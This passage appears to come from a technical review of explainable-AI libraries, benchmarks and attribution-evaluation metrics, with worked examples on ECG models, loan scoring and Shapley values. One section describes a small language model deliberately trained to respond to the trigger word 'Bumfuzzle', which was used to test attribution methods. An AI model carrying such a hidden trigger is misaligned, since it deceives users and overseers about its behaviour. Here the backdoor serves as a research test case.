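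OmniXAI still needed separate settings for individual methods, such as the layer for Grad-CAM or the features that a counterfactual may not change. Its listed methods included no concept-based explanations. Jang and Jo add that it does not directly support multichannel time series, such as heart recordings.

Newer libraries have often specialised. *CEL* (2026) gives counterfactual methods one standard interface and one format for results, while SWXAI covers attribution and related methods for three types of data. Each makes its own field easier to work in, but the number of connections falls from 120 to 22 only if everyone uses the same interface. If six libraries each had their own interface and covered all ten models and twelve methods, they would need 6 × 22 = 132 connections, more than the original 120.

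### ExECG

ExECG, the framework by Jang and Jo, handles only heart recordings (electrocardiograms), so Jang and Jo could standardise details that a general-purpose library has to leave open. Every input has the shape (B, L, T), where B is the number of recordings, L the number of leads (electrical views of the heart) and T the number of time samples. A ten-second recording with 12 leads and 250 samples per second therefore has L = 12 and T = 2,500. ExECG also fixes the order of the leads and the sampling rate.

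The wrapper around each model has four calls:

- `preprocess` converts the standard input into the layout that the model expects.
- `predict` runs the model and returns its raw output.
- `get_features` returns the activations of the layers the user names and, on request, their gradients.
- `postprocess` converts the raw output into a standard form, such as probabilities.

If a model expects the time dimension before the lead dimension, the user supplies one short function that swaps them and another that applies softmax. The explanation methods do not need to change.

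All three kinds of explanation share one command, `explain`, which takes a recording and the number of the output to explain. The user changes methods by choosing a different explainer, which may need extra settings.

The display follows the charts cardiologists already read. Attributions appear as coloured bands aligned with the waveform, and a counterfactual as a second line over the original. TCAV scores have their own plot with confidence intervals. A combined chart places attributions and counterfactuals on the usual 12-lead grid and shows which concepts mattered.

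Jang and Jo tested the framework on a network that detects atrial fibrillation. They ran six attribution methods on one recording. Four of them (Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a plain gradient map) highlighted the region of the P wave, a small bump that is often absent or much weaker in this condition. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++ highlighted other regions. Jang and Jo conclude that the network relies on the P wave because four methods agreed.

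This evidence is weaker than a four-to-two split suggests, because the four methods are not independent. Guided Grad-CAM is computed partly from the Grad-CAM heatmap, and SmoothGrad averages plain gradient maps, so the agreement among the four is closer to agreement between two independent methods.

The counterfactual gives some separate support, because the P wave was weaker in the altered recording and the predicted probability rose from 0.0005 to 0.7712. However, the generator also changed other features, including the intervals between heartbeats, so the rise does not show how much the P wave contributed.

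With TCAV, Jang and Jo tested four concepts. "Atrial fibrillation" scored well above 0.5 in every layer they examined, "sinus rhythm" (the normal rhythm) scored lower, and "bradycardia" (a slow heartbeat) and "T-wave abnormal" (an abnormality in the part of the trace that follows the main spike) stayed close to 0.5. The high score is unsurprising because the network was trained to detect atrial fibrillation, and almost any accurate detector should respond to that concept. The scores near 0.5 are more informative because they suggest that the network does not depend much on a slow heartbeat or an abnormal T wave.

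The combination is more useful in a second case, in which a network estimates the level of potassium in the blood. High potassium produces tall, pointed T waves, a wider main spike and a longer delay between the P wave and the spike. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient map emphasised the T wave, while the Grad-CAM methods spread their scores over the spike and the T wave. Integrated Gradients had disagreed with SmoothGrad and the plain gradient map in the first case, so a user could not have predicted from that case which methods would agree in this one.

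The "T-wave abnormal" concept also scored high for the potassium network. This result is more informative than the one for atrial fibrillation because the concept differs from what the network predicts. The counterfactual showed all three signs of high potassium, including the longer delay, which was not evident in the attribution maps. However, Jang and Jo give two different figures for the resulting rise in the prediction, from 0.005 to 0.5395 in the text and from 0.33 to 0.60 in a caption.

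Jang and Jo say their evaluation is limited to a single use case, and they leave other tasks, datasets and network types to future work. The potassium example widens the range of tasks somewhat but uses the same type of network. Jang and Jo also did not measure how much work ExECG saves, so the code counts in *SWXAI* are better evidence on that point.

### A shared call without a shared meaning

Two methods can be called in the same way and still return outputs that mean different things. *ExplainBench* (Afful, 2025) puts SHAP, LIME and the counterfactual method DiCE behind a single command that takes one case and returns a dictionary, a list of labelled values. For someone refused a bank loan, SHAP might return −0.3 under the label "income", and DiCE might return 45,000. The first number is income's contribution to the model's output, and the second is an income at which the model would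 have decided differently. A program can read both without error, but subtracting one from the other or ranking them together would be meaningless.

Attribution scores from Integrated Gradients add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the input, whereas the values in a rescaled Grad-CAM heatmap have no such total. A library that displays both in the same colours could make misleading comparisons easier, because equally dark patches may look equally important when the numbers behind them are on different scales.

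A common interface also leaves some method-specific arguments in place. In ExECG, a user who switches from Grad-CAM to TCAV still has to choose the concepts, and in OmniXAI, a user who runs Integrated Gradients on text has to specify the layer that turns words into numbers. Better software could fill in technical details such as the layer, but the user would still have to decide what the explanation should be about. A user who accepts a default baseline has still made a choice, perhaps without noticing.

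Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, proposes a common way to describe explanations that would make such choices visible. It covers attribution, counterfactual and concept-based methods, among others, and attaches a record of sources, assumptions and limitations to each claim. In the loan example, the record could state that −0.3 is relative to an average applicant and that 45,000 assumes nothing else about the applicant changes. The two numbers would still mean different things, but readers could see the difference.

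Library builders can accept all of this and still defend the common interface, because it makes side-by-side comparisons of methods easy to run and repeat. In the atrial fibrillation case, all six attribution methods used the same network, recording and wrapper, so the methods or their settings must explain why Integrated Gradients highlighted a different region. One possible cause is the baseline for Integrated Gradients, which Jang and Jo do not state. With a common interface, another researcher could test this by changing that one setting and rerunning the comparison.

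When each run takes little effort, researchers can also make much larger comparisons. In *A novel post-hoc explanation comparison metric and applications*, Mitra and Gilpin (2023) compared SHAP and LIME on 64 models, using OmniXAI as part of their software. All the models came from scikit-learn, so they already shared a set of calls. For each pair of explanations, Mitra and Gilpin ranked the features by importance and scored the similarity of the two rankings, giving more weight to the top places. Identical rankings score 1. With five features, swapping the first two gives a score of 0.775, and swapping the last two gives 0.925.

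In a study of 64 models, the average agreement between SHAP and LIME differed significantly between models that predict a number and models that choose a class. The models all ran with default settings, so the result may not hold for carefully tuned ones. But a study of one or two models could not have found such a pattern, and few researchers would write separate explanation code for 64 models to look for it.

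## The case for shared tests

Mitra and Gilpin measured how closely SHAP and LIME agreed on 64 models, but an agreement score does not show which method came closer to what the models compute. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of data, models and metrics for comparing methods, are built to answer that question. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry noted in *BEExAI* (2024) that shared annotated datasets and well-defined metrics speed up progress in other areas of machine learning. For example, researchers can test a new image classifier on the same pictures as an old one and reject it if it makes more mistakes.

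Explanation methods are rarely compared on a shared test. The correct label for a photograph of a zebra is "zebra", but the correct heatmap depends on what happens inside the network, which usually nobody knows. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) observe in *Quantus* that researchers therefore keep inventing their own evaluations, with different settings and preprocessing, and get different or even contradictory results. Other researchers just show a few convincing examples. Such examples favour explanations that match what people expect to see, because a heatmap that covers the zebra looks right even if the network relied on the grass.

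On this view, methods accumulate because there is no shared test. When a new method wins on one test, users of an older method can point to a different one. No result settles which method is better, so nobody has a strong reason to retire a method or its code. An agreed test could reduce the number of methods, and each one retired would leave one fewer pipeline to maintain. Whether developers would abandon a method because of a bad score is an open question, but without an agreed test they have little basis for doing so.

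### Tests that change the input

One common test deletes the features that an attribution ranks highest and records how far the model's output falls. If those features mattered, the output should fall sharply.

Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a 0.90 probability of repaying. A feature is deleted by replacing its value with the average over all applicants. Deleting income lowers the probability by 0.50, deleting savings lowers it by 0.20, and deleting age lowers it by 0.10. In this simple model, the effects of deleting several features add up. Explanation A ranks income first, savings second, and age third, while explanation B ranks them in the opposite order.

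| Features deleted | Output, following A | Output, following B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top one | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Top two | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The usual summary of these outputs is the area under their curve. With the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the area is 0.37 for A and 0.63 for B, and A does better because a smaller area is better. An insertion test instead starts from the average applicant and restores the features in order of rank, so A's outputs are 0.10, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. Here a larger area is better, and A again does better, with 0.63 to B's 0.37.

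Two related metrics score a selected set of features instead of a whole ranking. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines comprehensiveness as the fall in the output when the program deletes the selected features, and sufficiency as the fall when it keeps only those features. If A selects income alone, its comprehensiveness is 0.50 and its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. If B selects age alone, its comprehensiveness is 0.10 and its sufficiency is 0.70. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, so A scores better on both metrics. However, Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two metrics can also rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

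All these tests assume that the replacement value removes the feature's information. Sithakoul and colleagues list several candidates, including zero, the average, the median and a value from another case. They chose zero for their benchmark because it tends to bring a neural network's output close to zero, but they say the effect of this choice on the scores needs more research. A replacement can also create an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph full of black squares. The output may then fall because the picture is unusual, whether or not the hidden pixels mattered.

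Deletion also works badly when features can stand in for each other. For example, a model might predict repayment if either income or savings is high. If an applicant has plenty of both, deleting either one alone doesn't change the prediction. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, warns of misleading results in such cases.

Infidelity is a more general metric, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019). It compares the change in output that an attribution predicts with the change that actually occurs:

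$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f$ the model and $\phi$ the attribution. The program subtracts a random change $I$ from the input, and $\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over many such changes. A score of 0 is perfect.

In the loan example, each feature counts as 1 when it has the applicant's own value and 0 when it has the average value. The attribution (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) for income, savings and age predicts every change exactly. The attribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.1) is wrong by 0.1 on both income and savings. If the test deletes one feature at a time, the second attribution's infidelity is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0) / 3, or about 0.007. If the test always deletes all three together, the predicted and actual changes are both 0.8, so both attributions have an infidelity of 0.

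Yeh and colleagues prove that different changes to the input favour different explanation methods. When the only change is a jump to a fixed baseline, any attribution that satisfies completeness is optimal, which covers Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. When the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, the plain gradient is optimal. Random deletions with KernelSHAP's weights favour Shapley values. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues see this as a strength because one formula covers many methods. They also used the formula, a metric for comparing explanation methods, to derive two new ones.

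Their other metric, max-sensitivity, measures stability as the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by no more than a set distance. As Yeh and colleagues point out, an explanation that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable but useless. A stability score is therefore informative only alongside a measure of faithfulness.

### Tests that change the model

Some heatmaps look sensible because they trace the edges of objects, which a program can do without any information about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, generating a new heatmap for the same picture, and comparing it with the original. If the two look alike, the explanation cannot depend much on what the network has learned.

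Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the idea with the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so any change in the weights changes the explanation. For deep networks, they randomise the weights all at once, layer by layer in a cascade, or one layer at a time while the others stay fixed. A companion test compares a network trained on correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels.

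*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the model's weights or training data. Guided Grad-CAM was one of the four methods that agreed on the P wave in Jang and Jo's test, so this result further weakens that evidence.

The check can expose a bad method, but passing it does not show that a method is good, since a formula that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass. Failures are also open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments with pictures that contain two objects, where the task determines which one matters. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit. The heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation differed clearly from those of a random network, so the method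 passed, as did the plain gradient. Guided Backpropagation's earlier failure may therefore have been due as much to the pictures and the task as to the method.

Researchers still reuse the check, as benchmark builders hope they will. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image network, randomising the layers step by step from the deepest, and reports the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after.

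ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", addresses the problem of strange inputs. It deletes the top-ranked features from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on data with these gaps, they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. But the test requires a lot of computation, since comparing six methods at five levels of deletion takes 30 training runs. It also tests a different model from the one being explained. If income is removed from the loan data, a new model can learn to use savings instead and lose almost no accuracy, even though the original model relied on income. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore warn that retraining can change a model in uncontrolled ways.

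### Quantus and OpenXAI

Many of these tests are available in Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations. The paper by Hedström and colleagues lists 27 metrics in a comparison with other libraries, where Captum and AI Explainability 360 have two each. The collection has kept growing, and a project description on Ecosyste.ms, a software index, gives more than 35. Quantus sorts them into six categories:

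- Faithfulness metrics include deletion tests.
- Robustness metrics, such as max-sensitivity, check whether small changes in the input leave the explanation much the same.
- Localisation metrics check whether the heatmap falls on a marked region, usually the object in the picture.
- Complexity metrics favour explanations that use few features.
- Randomisation metrics include the test by Adebayo and colleagues.
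- Axiomatic metrics check mathematical properties such as completeness.

A user who supplies the model, the inputs and the finished attributions can run a deletion test with a single line of code. That line also contains the settings behind the score, such as replacing deleted pixels with black and ignoring the signs of the attributions. Hedström and colleagues caution that scores can depend heavily on such settings, and they added warnings to the software for this reason. In one of their demonstrations, changing the rule for replacing pixels changed the ranking of the explanation methods.

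Quantus provides metrics but no fixed benchmark. OpenXAI (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) adds datasets and trained models. It covers seven real tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit, reoffending and heart disease, and one artificial dataset. Each dataset comes with a logistic regression and a small neural network, for a total of 16 models. The benchmark runs six attribution methods and a control that assigns random scores. The original 2022 release included what *OpenXAI* calls the first public leaderboards for explanation methods.

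In one test on a dataset of home-equity credit applications, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients matched the reference explanation of the logistic regression perfectly. LIME identified 91% of the most important features, SHAP 20% and the random control 15%.

However, the gradient of a logistic regression is always proportional to the model's coefficients, so it scores perfectly when the coefficients are used as the reference. SHAP measures roughly the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. For an applicant with an average income, SHAP gives income a value near zero, however large its coefficient. SHAP's low test score therefore shows mainly that SHAP and the reference define importance differently.

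On one stability metric, Integrated Gradients scored −0.70 on the artificial dataset, LIME 12.17 and the random control 12.34, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. By that measure, LIME was barely more stable than random numbers. These scores are for the settings Agarwal and colleagues chose, and LIME's random sampling makes it sensitive to those settings.

The artificial dataset provides a known-answer test, in which the correct explanation is known in advance. Such tests are harder to build than they seem. Suppose the true label depends only on features A and B, but C closely follows A and D closely follows B. A model can learn to use C and D instead and still be accurate. An explanation that correctly reports C and D would fail the test, because the test compares it with the rule that produced the labels, not the rule the model learned.

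Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by making all the features independent. Their generator produces separate clusters of points, chooses at random which features matter in each cluster, and computes the labels from those features. They prove that any perfectly accurate model trained on such data must follow the intended explanation, but the proof gives no guarantee for real models, which are never perfectly accurate.

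### XAI-Units

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network follows a known rule. Each network comes with matching artificial data and tests one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one small piece of a program.

The simplest network returns a weighted sum of its features. In another, some features cancel others, just as a normal temperature may no longer be reassuring if the patient recently took a fever-reducing drug. Others respond to a feature whose value is zero, or compute logical rules such as OR. Lee and colleagues ran DeepLIFT, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP, Shapley value sampling and two versions of LIME on these networks. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

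Every method did well on the weighted sum. The table gives the average squared error on two harder tests, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | Cancelling features, hand-built | Cancelling features, trained | OR rule, hand-built | OR rule, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
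| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.180 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| LIME (plain linear version) | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.064 | 0.063 |

The three gradient-based methods make the same error on the hand-built cancelling network because the gradient inside the network becomes zero when one feature cancels another, so neither feature gets credit. Suppose a temperature reading would add 5 to the output and the drug cancels it. The reference answer is +5 for the temperature and −5 for the drug, because Lee and colleagues define the temperature's share as its effect without the drug. Exact Shapley values, which average over both orders of adding the features, would be +2.5 and −2.5. The "known" answer therefore depends on a choice about how to share credit, although an answer of zero for both features is clearly less informative.

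KernelSHAP's poor results are more surprising, because it estimates the same quantity as Shapley value sampling. Lee and colleagues attribute the results to the linear model that KernelSHAP fits. Too few samples are a likelier cause, because the fit gives exact Shapley values if the program tries every subset of features. A known-answer test can thus catch a program that approximates its method's definition badly. XAI-Units also exposed a discrepancy in Captum's version of DeepLIFT.

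Integrated Gradients failed most clearly on text. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to give one fixed response whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". A good attribution method should give that word nearly all the credit and score close to 1. Deleting words one at a time scored 1.000, Shapley value sampling 0.669, LIME 0.367, KernelSHAP 0.135 and Integrated Gradients 0.040.

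The probable reason is that the method follows a straight path from baseline to input. Along the path from a blank to "Bumfuzzle", it collects gradients at intermediate points that correspond to no possible text. The same method was perfect on the hand-built OR network, which suggests that no single ranking of methods will hold for every kind of data.

These clear differences came from a version of the model that Lee and colleagues had trained very strongly on the trigger. It solved only 8% of school mathematics problems in a test, compared with about 50% for the original model. A more gently trained version kept its mathematical ability and still responded to the trigger every time. On that version, the methods ranked in the same order, but the best scored only 0.078 and Integrated Gradients scored −0.006.

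A reasonable objection is that hand-built networks may not resemble trained ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that only a hand-built model guarantees the correct answer, that the behaviours they test also occur in practice, and that users can check the results against the benchmark's trained networks.

Those trained networks partly support the objection. On the OR rule, gradient times input has by far the largest error on the hand-built network but does better than KernelSHAP on the trained one. The trained network computes the rule almost perfectly, so an inaccurate model cannot explain the change. On cancelling features, Integrated Gradients has three times the error of Shapley value sampling on the hand-built network but slightly less on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients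 vanish. The general pattern changes less, since Shapley value sampling does well and KernelSHAP does poorly in all four columns.

Without a hand-built model, the image tests cannot distinguish a wrong explanation from unexpected behaviour by the network. Lee and colleagues trained networks to recognise shapes on backgrounds that gave no clue to the answer. About 95% of the attribution fell on the shape with a convolutional network, but only about 70% did with a vision transformer, a different type of image network. Either the transformer really used the background or the explanations were wrong.

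### How many tests there are

The tests have multiplied much as the methods did. In a June 2025 review, Dembinsky and colleagues looked for papers that proposed a new automatic way to evaluate explanations. They found 362 publications with more than 400 metrics, many of which differed only in settings or in details of the data. After merging similar metrics, they still had 41 groups.

The largest group of metrics, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a reference answer drawn from artificial data or human annotators. Deletion and related tests account for 75 publications, retraining for 10 and randomising the weights for 5. Eight groups have only one publication each. Attribution has the best coverage, with 25 applicable groups, while Dembinsky and colleagues found only six groups with documented use for concept-based explanations. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good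 score, so a researcher who measures an infidelity of 0.007 can rank an explanation against others but cannot say whether it is good enough.

Software covers only part of this range. In *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023) compared 86 metrics from 17 libraries with the 12 quality criteria from the earlier review by Nauta and colleagues. Quantus had the widest coverage, with six criteria, while eight libraries covered only one. No library tested five of the criteria, including whether an explanation meets its users' needs and how much users can control it. Some of these criteria require studies with people, so better code would not close every gap. Le and colleagues also found that different libraries returned different values for infidelity, so a shared metric name does not guarantee the same result.

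New evaluation packages keep appearing. BEExAI has nine metrics and results on more than 50 datasets. In February 2025, Seth, Rathore and colleagues, in *XAI_EVALS*, criticized the "fragmentation of existing evaluation frameworks" and offered another package to remedy it. The package's formula for sufficiency measures the fall in output when only the top features remain, the same quantity that Shanklin and colleagues describe. A low score is good by that formula, but Seth and colleagues say that a high score is good. Their faithfulness formula multiplies the size of each attribution by the change in output, so multiplying all of a method's attributions by ten could improve its score tenfold.

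Le and colleagues recommend adding new metrics to existing libraries. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) did so by making its new measure of explanation quality available in Quantus. This spares users another installation and another set of input formats, though it does not reduce the number of metrics.

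## The case for fixing the question before the method

Shared libraries and benchmarks make explanation methods easier to run and rank. Some researchers think the question an explanation should answer must be settled first, because two methods often compute different quantities. One method may measure how far a loan applicant's score lies from the average score, while another measures how the score would respond to a small pay rise. A common command or metric cannot settle which number the applicant should look at, because that depends on what the applicant wants to know.

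Some researchers who take this view accept that there are many methods, but want every explanation to come with the question it answers. Others want the field to produce fewer methods, and some of these researchers would rather replace complex models with ones that people can read.

### Five choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between attribution methods to five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. These choices also determine which question each method answers.

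The value function $v(S)$ is the model's expected output from the features in a set $S$ alone. Its definition includes the rule for filling in values for the features outside $S$.

The reference is the case a method compares the input with. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the effect of this choice with a model that multiplies two numbers, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients credits each number with 1/2. With (1, 0) as the reference, it credits the first number with 0 and the second with 1, because only the second number changes between (1, 0) and (1, 1).

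The path can change the answer even when its endpoints are fixed. Suppose a program moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising the first number and then the second. Their product stays at zero until the second number starts to rise, so the second number gets all the credit. If the program raises the second number first, the first number gets all the credit. The credits add up to 1 in every case, so completeness gives no reason to prefer any of these paths.

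The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs a method such as LIME uses, and how often. If the model's output follows a curve, altered inputs very close to the original show the local slope, while widely scattered ones show the overall trend. LRP and DeepLIFT pass a quantity backwards through the network and need a conservation rule to divide it, so two versions of LRP could give the same pair of inputs scores of either 6 and −2 or 4.8 and −0.8.

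Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects the differences in those choices.

### One prediction, three correct answers

Shapley values show how much can depend on the value function alone. SHAP and its variants aim to compute

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

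Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The bracketed term is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order of all the features, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change from adding feature $i$, over all possible orders.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one formula for dividing credit, now called the Shapley value, meets four conditions. Applied to a model's features, the conditions are that the shares add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and adding two value functions adds their shares. But the proof starts from a given value function, so it doesn't show which one to use.

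We can apply the formula to a version of the earlier example with two features that are always equal. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the features are both 0 or both 1, equally often. The input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. Before either feature is known, the expected output is 0.5.

If the program fills in each missing feature independently of the other, learning $x_1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, whether or not $x_2$ is already known. Learning $x_2$ does not change it, so the attributions are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

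Now suppose the program fills a missing feature with values that fit the known one. If $x_2$ is 1, $x_1$ must also be 1, so learning either feature first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and learning the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets half of the 0.5 increase, or 0.25.

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives a third answer. Along the whole path, the gradient is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, and each feature increases by 1, so the attributions are 1 and 0.

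| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, gaps filled independently | 0.5 | 0 | How much does each input move the model's output away from its average? |
| Shapley values, gaps filled to fit the known feature | 0.25 | 0.25 | How much does learning each value change the output we should expect? |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | How much does each input contribute to the difference from an all-zero case? |

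All of these results are calculated correctly. The two Shapley results differ only because they use different value functions. The first and last rows differ because they use different references. If Integrated Gradients used baselines drawn from the data, half of them (0, 0) and half (1, 1), its attributions would also average 0.5 and 0.

Suppose the first feature is an applicant's district and the second is their ethnicity, and the two always coincide in this town. An auditor who wants to know whether the model reads the ethnicity column needs the first calculation, which correctly gives ethnicity a zero. That zero would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the decisions differ by ethnicity.

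Experts disagree about which value function to prefer. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent filling for almost all purposes, because using fitted values means mistaking association for causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer fitted values for risk management, because independent filling tests the model on cases that never occur. In the example, independent filling requires the model's output for the input (1, 0), which does not appear in the data.

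Users may also interpret an attribution as information about the world when it can only describe the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and several other methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity the model predicts. Suppose one sensor records a patient's heartbeat plus background noise, and a second sensor records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, even though the second is unrelated to the patient's heart. A non-zero attribution to the second sensor is therefore correct for an engineer studying the model but misleading for a doctor looking for signs of disease.

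### What many methods have in common

If methods differ in a few choices, describing those choices might replace a long list of names. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods this way. All of them simulate removing features, and three choices define each one: how it removes a feature, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the effect.

Occlusion and RISE both replace hidden features with zeros and record the prediction. Occlusion hides one feature at a time, while RISE hides random groups of features and, for each feature, averages the predictions made with it visible. KernelSHAP and the permutation test both replace hidden features with values drawn independently of the remaining features. But KernelSHAP explains a single prediction, while the permutation test measures how much hiding one feature worsens the model's performance on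 a whole dataset.

This suggests a simpler design for software libraries, with one component for each way of removing features and one for each kind of summary, instead of a separate program for each of the 26 methods. However, the same design makes new methods very easy to produce. Covert and colleagues created and compared more than 60 new ones by recombining these choices.

They do offer a reason to prefer some combinations, arguing that filling gaps with values that fit the known features is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This conflicts with the position of Janzing and colleagues, so the common description makes the dispute easier to state but doesn't settle it.

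Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) found a different common structure in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They show that eight attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all fit a simple model $g$ to the complex model $f$ around the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\;\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is a class of simple models, here linear ones. The neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution of random changes $\xi$ to the input, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the simple model and the model being explained. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both match the two models' gradients. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off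 and match the models' outputs.

Seven of the eight methods have existing implementations, and when Han and colleagues compared these with their own formulas, the explanations were very similar. However, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation do not fit the scheme, and it does not include counterfactual or concept-based explanations.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

Han and colleagues use this common structure to prove that no explanation is best in every neighbourhood. Suppose a model returns $x^2$ for inputs between −1 and 1, and a user wants an explanation at $x = 1$. The line $2x - 1$ closely approximates the model near that point. At 0.9, the line gives 0.80 and the model gives 0.81, but at −1 the line gives −3 and the model gives 1.

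The best single line for the whole range is flat at 0.5, with a maximum error of 0.5. According to the theorem, any explanation that works well in one neighbourhood has a maximum error in some other neighbourhood at least as large as the best line's. If the model is itself linear, the best line has no error and the theorem imposes no limit.

The result is limited because the bad neighbourhood could be one that nobody cares about. In practice, it means a user has to name a neighbourhood before asking which method is best. Han and colleagues recommend starting from the type of data. For continuous features, such as blood pressure, they suggest methods that add small random changes, such as SmoothGrad. For yes-or-no features, they suggest methods that switch features on and off, such as LIME and KernelSHAP.

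They also ran an experiment on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from national health and economic data. They altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest and checked how little the output changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. A benchmark with only one of these tests would have favoured one group of methods from the start. This is consistent with what Yeh and colleagues proved about infidelity.

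In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more troubling limit on methods that satisfy completeness and a condition they call linearity. Linearity requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

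Two models with a single feature $x$ show the problem. The baseline is $x = 0$ and the input is $x = 1$. Model A returns $x$. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at the input and keeps falling. Both outputs change from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so by completeness both attributions are 1. If the feature were income, a small pay rise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, and the applicant could not tell from the attribution which would happen.

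Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. A user looks at an attribution and decides which of two behaviours the model has near the input, such as rising or falling. For any such test,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Specificity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers for models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the guaranteed rate for models with the second. No test that relies on the attribution alone can guarantee better results than a coin flip, which has a specificity and sensitivity of 0.5.

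The theorem also requires that the baseline include cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to contain bent functions such as model B. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not. The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so it does not show that SHAP misleads on any particular network. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable, a broader claim than Bilodeau and colleagues prove.

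To test whether real networks pose the same problem as model B, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each explanation method to predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so the results may not apply to explanations that highlight larger regions.

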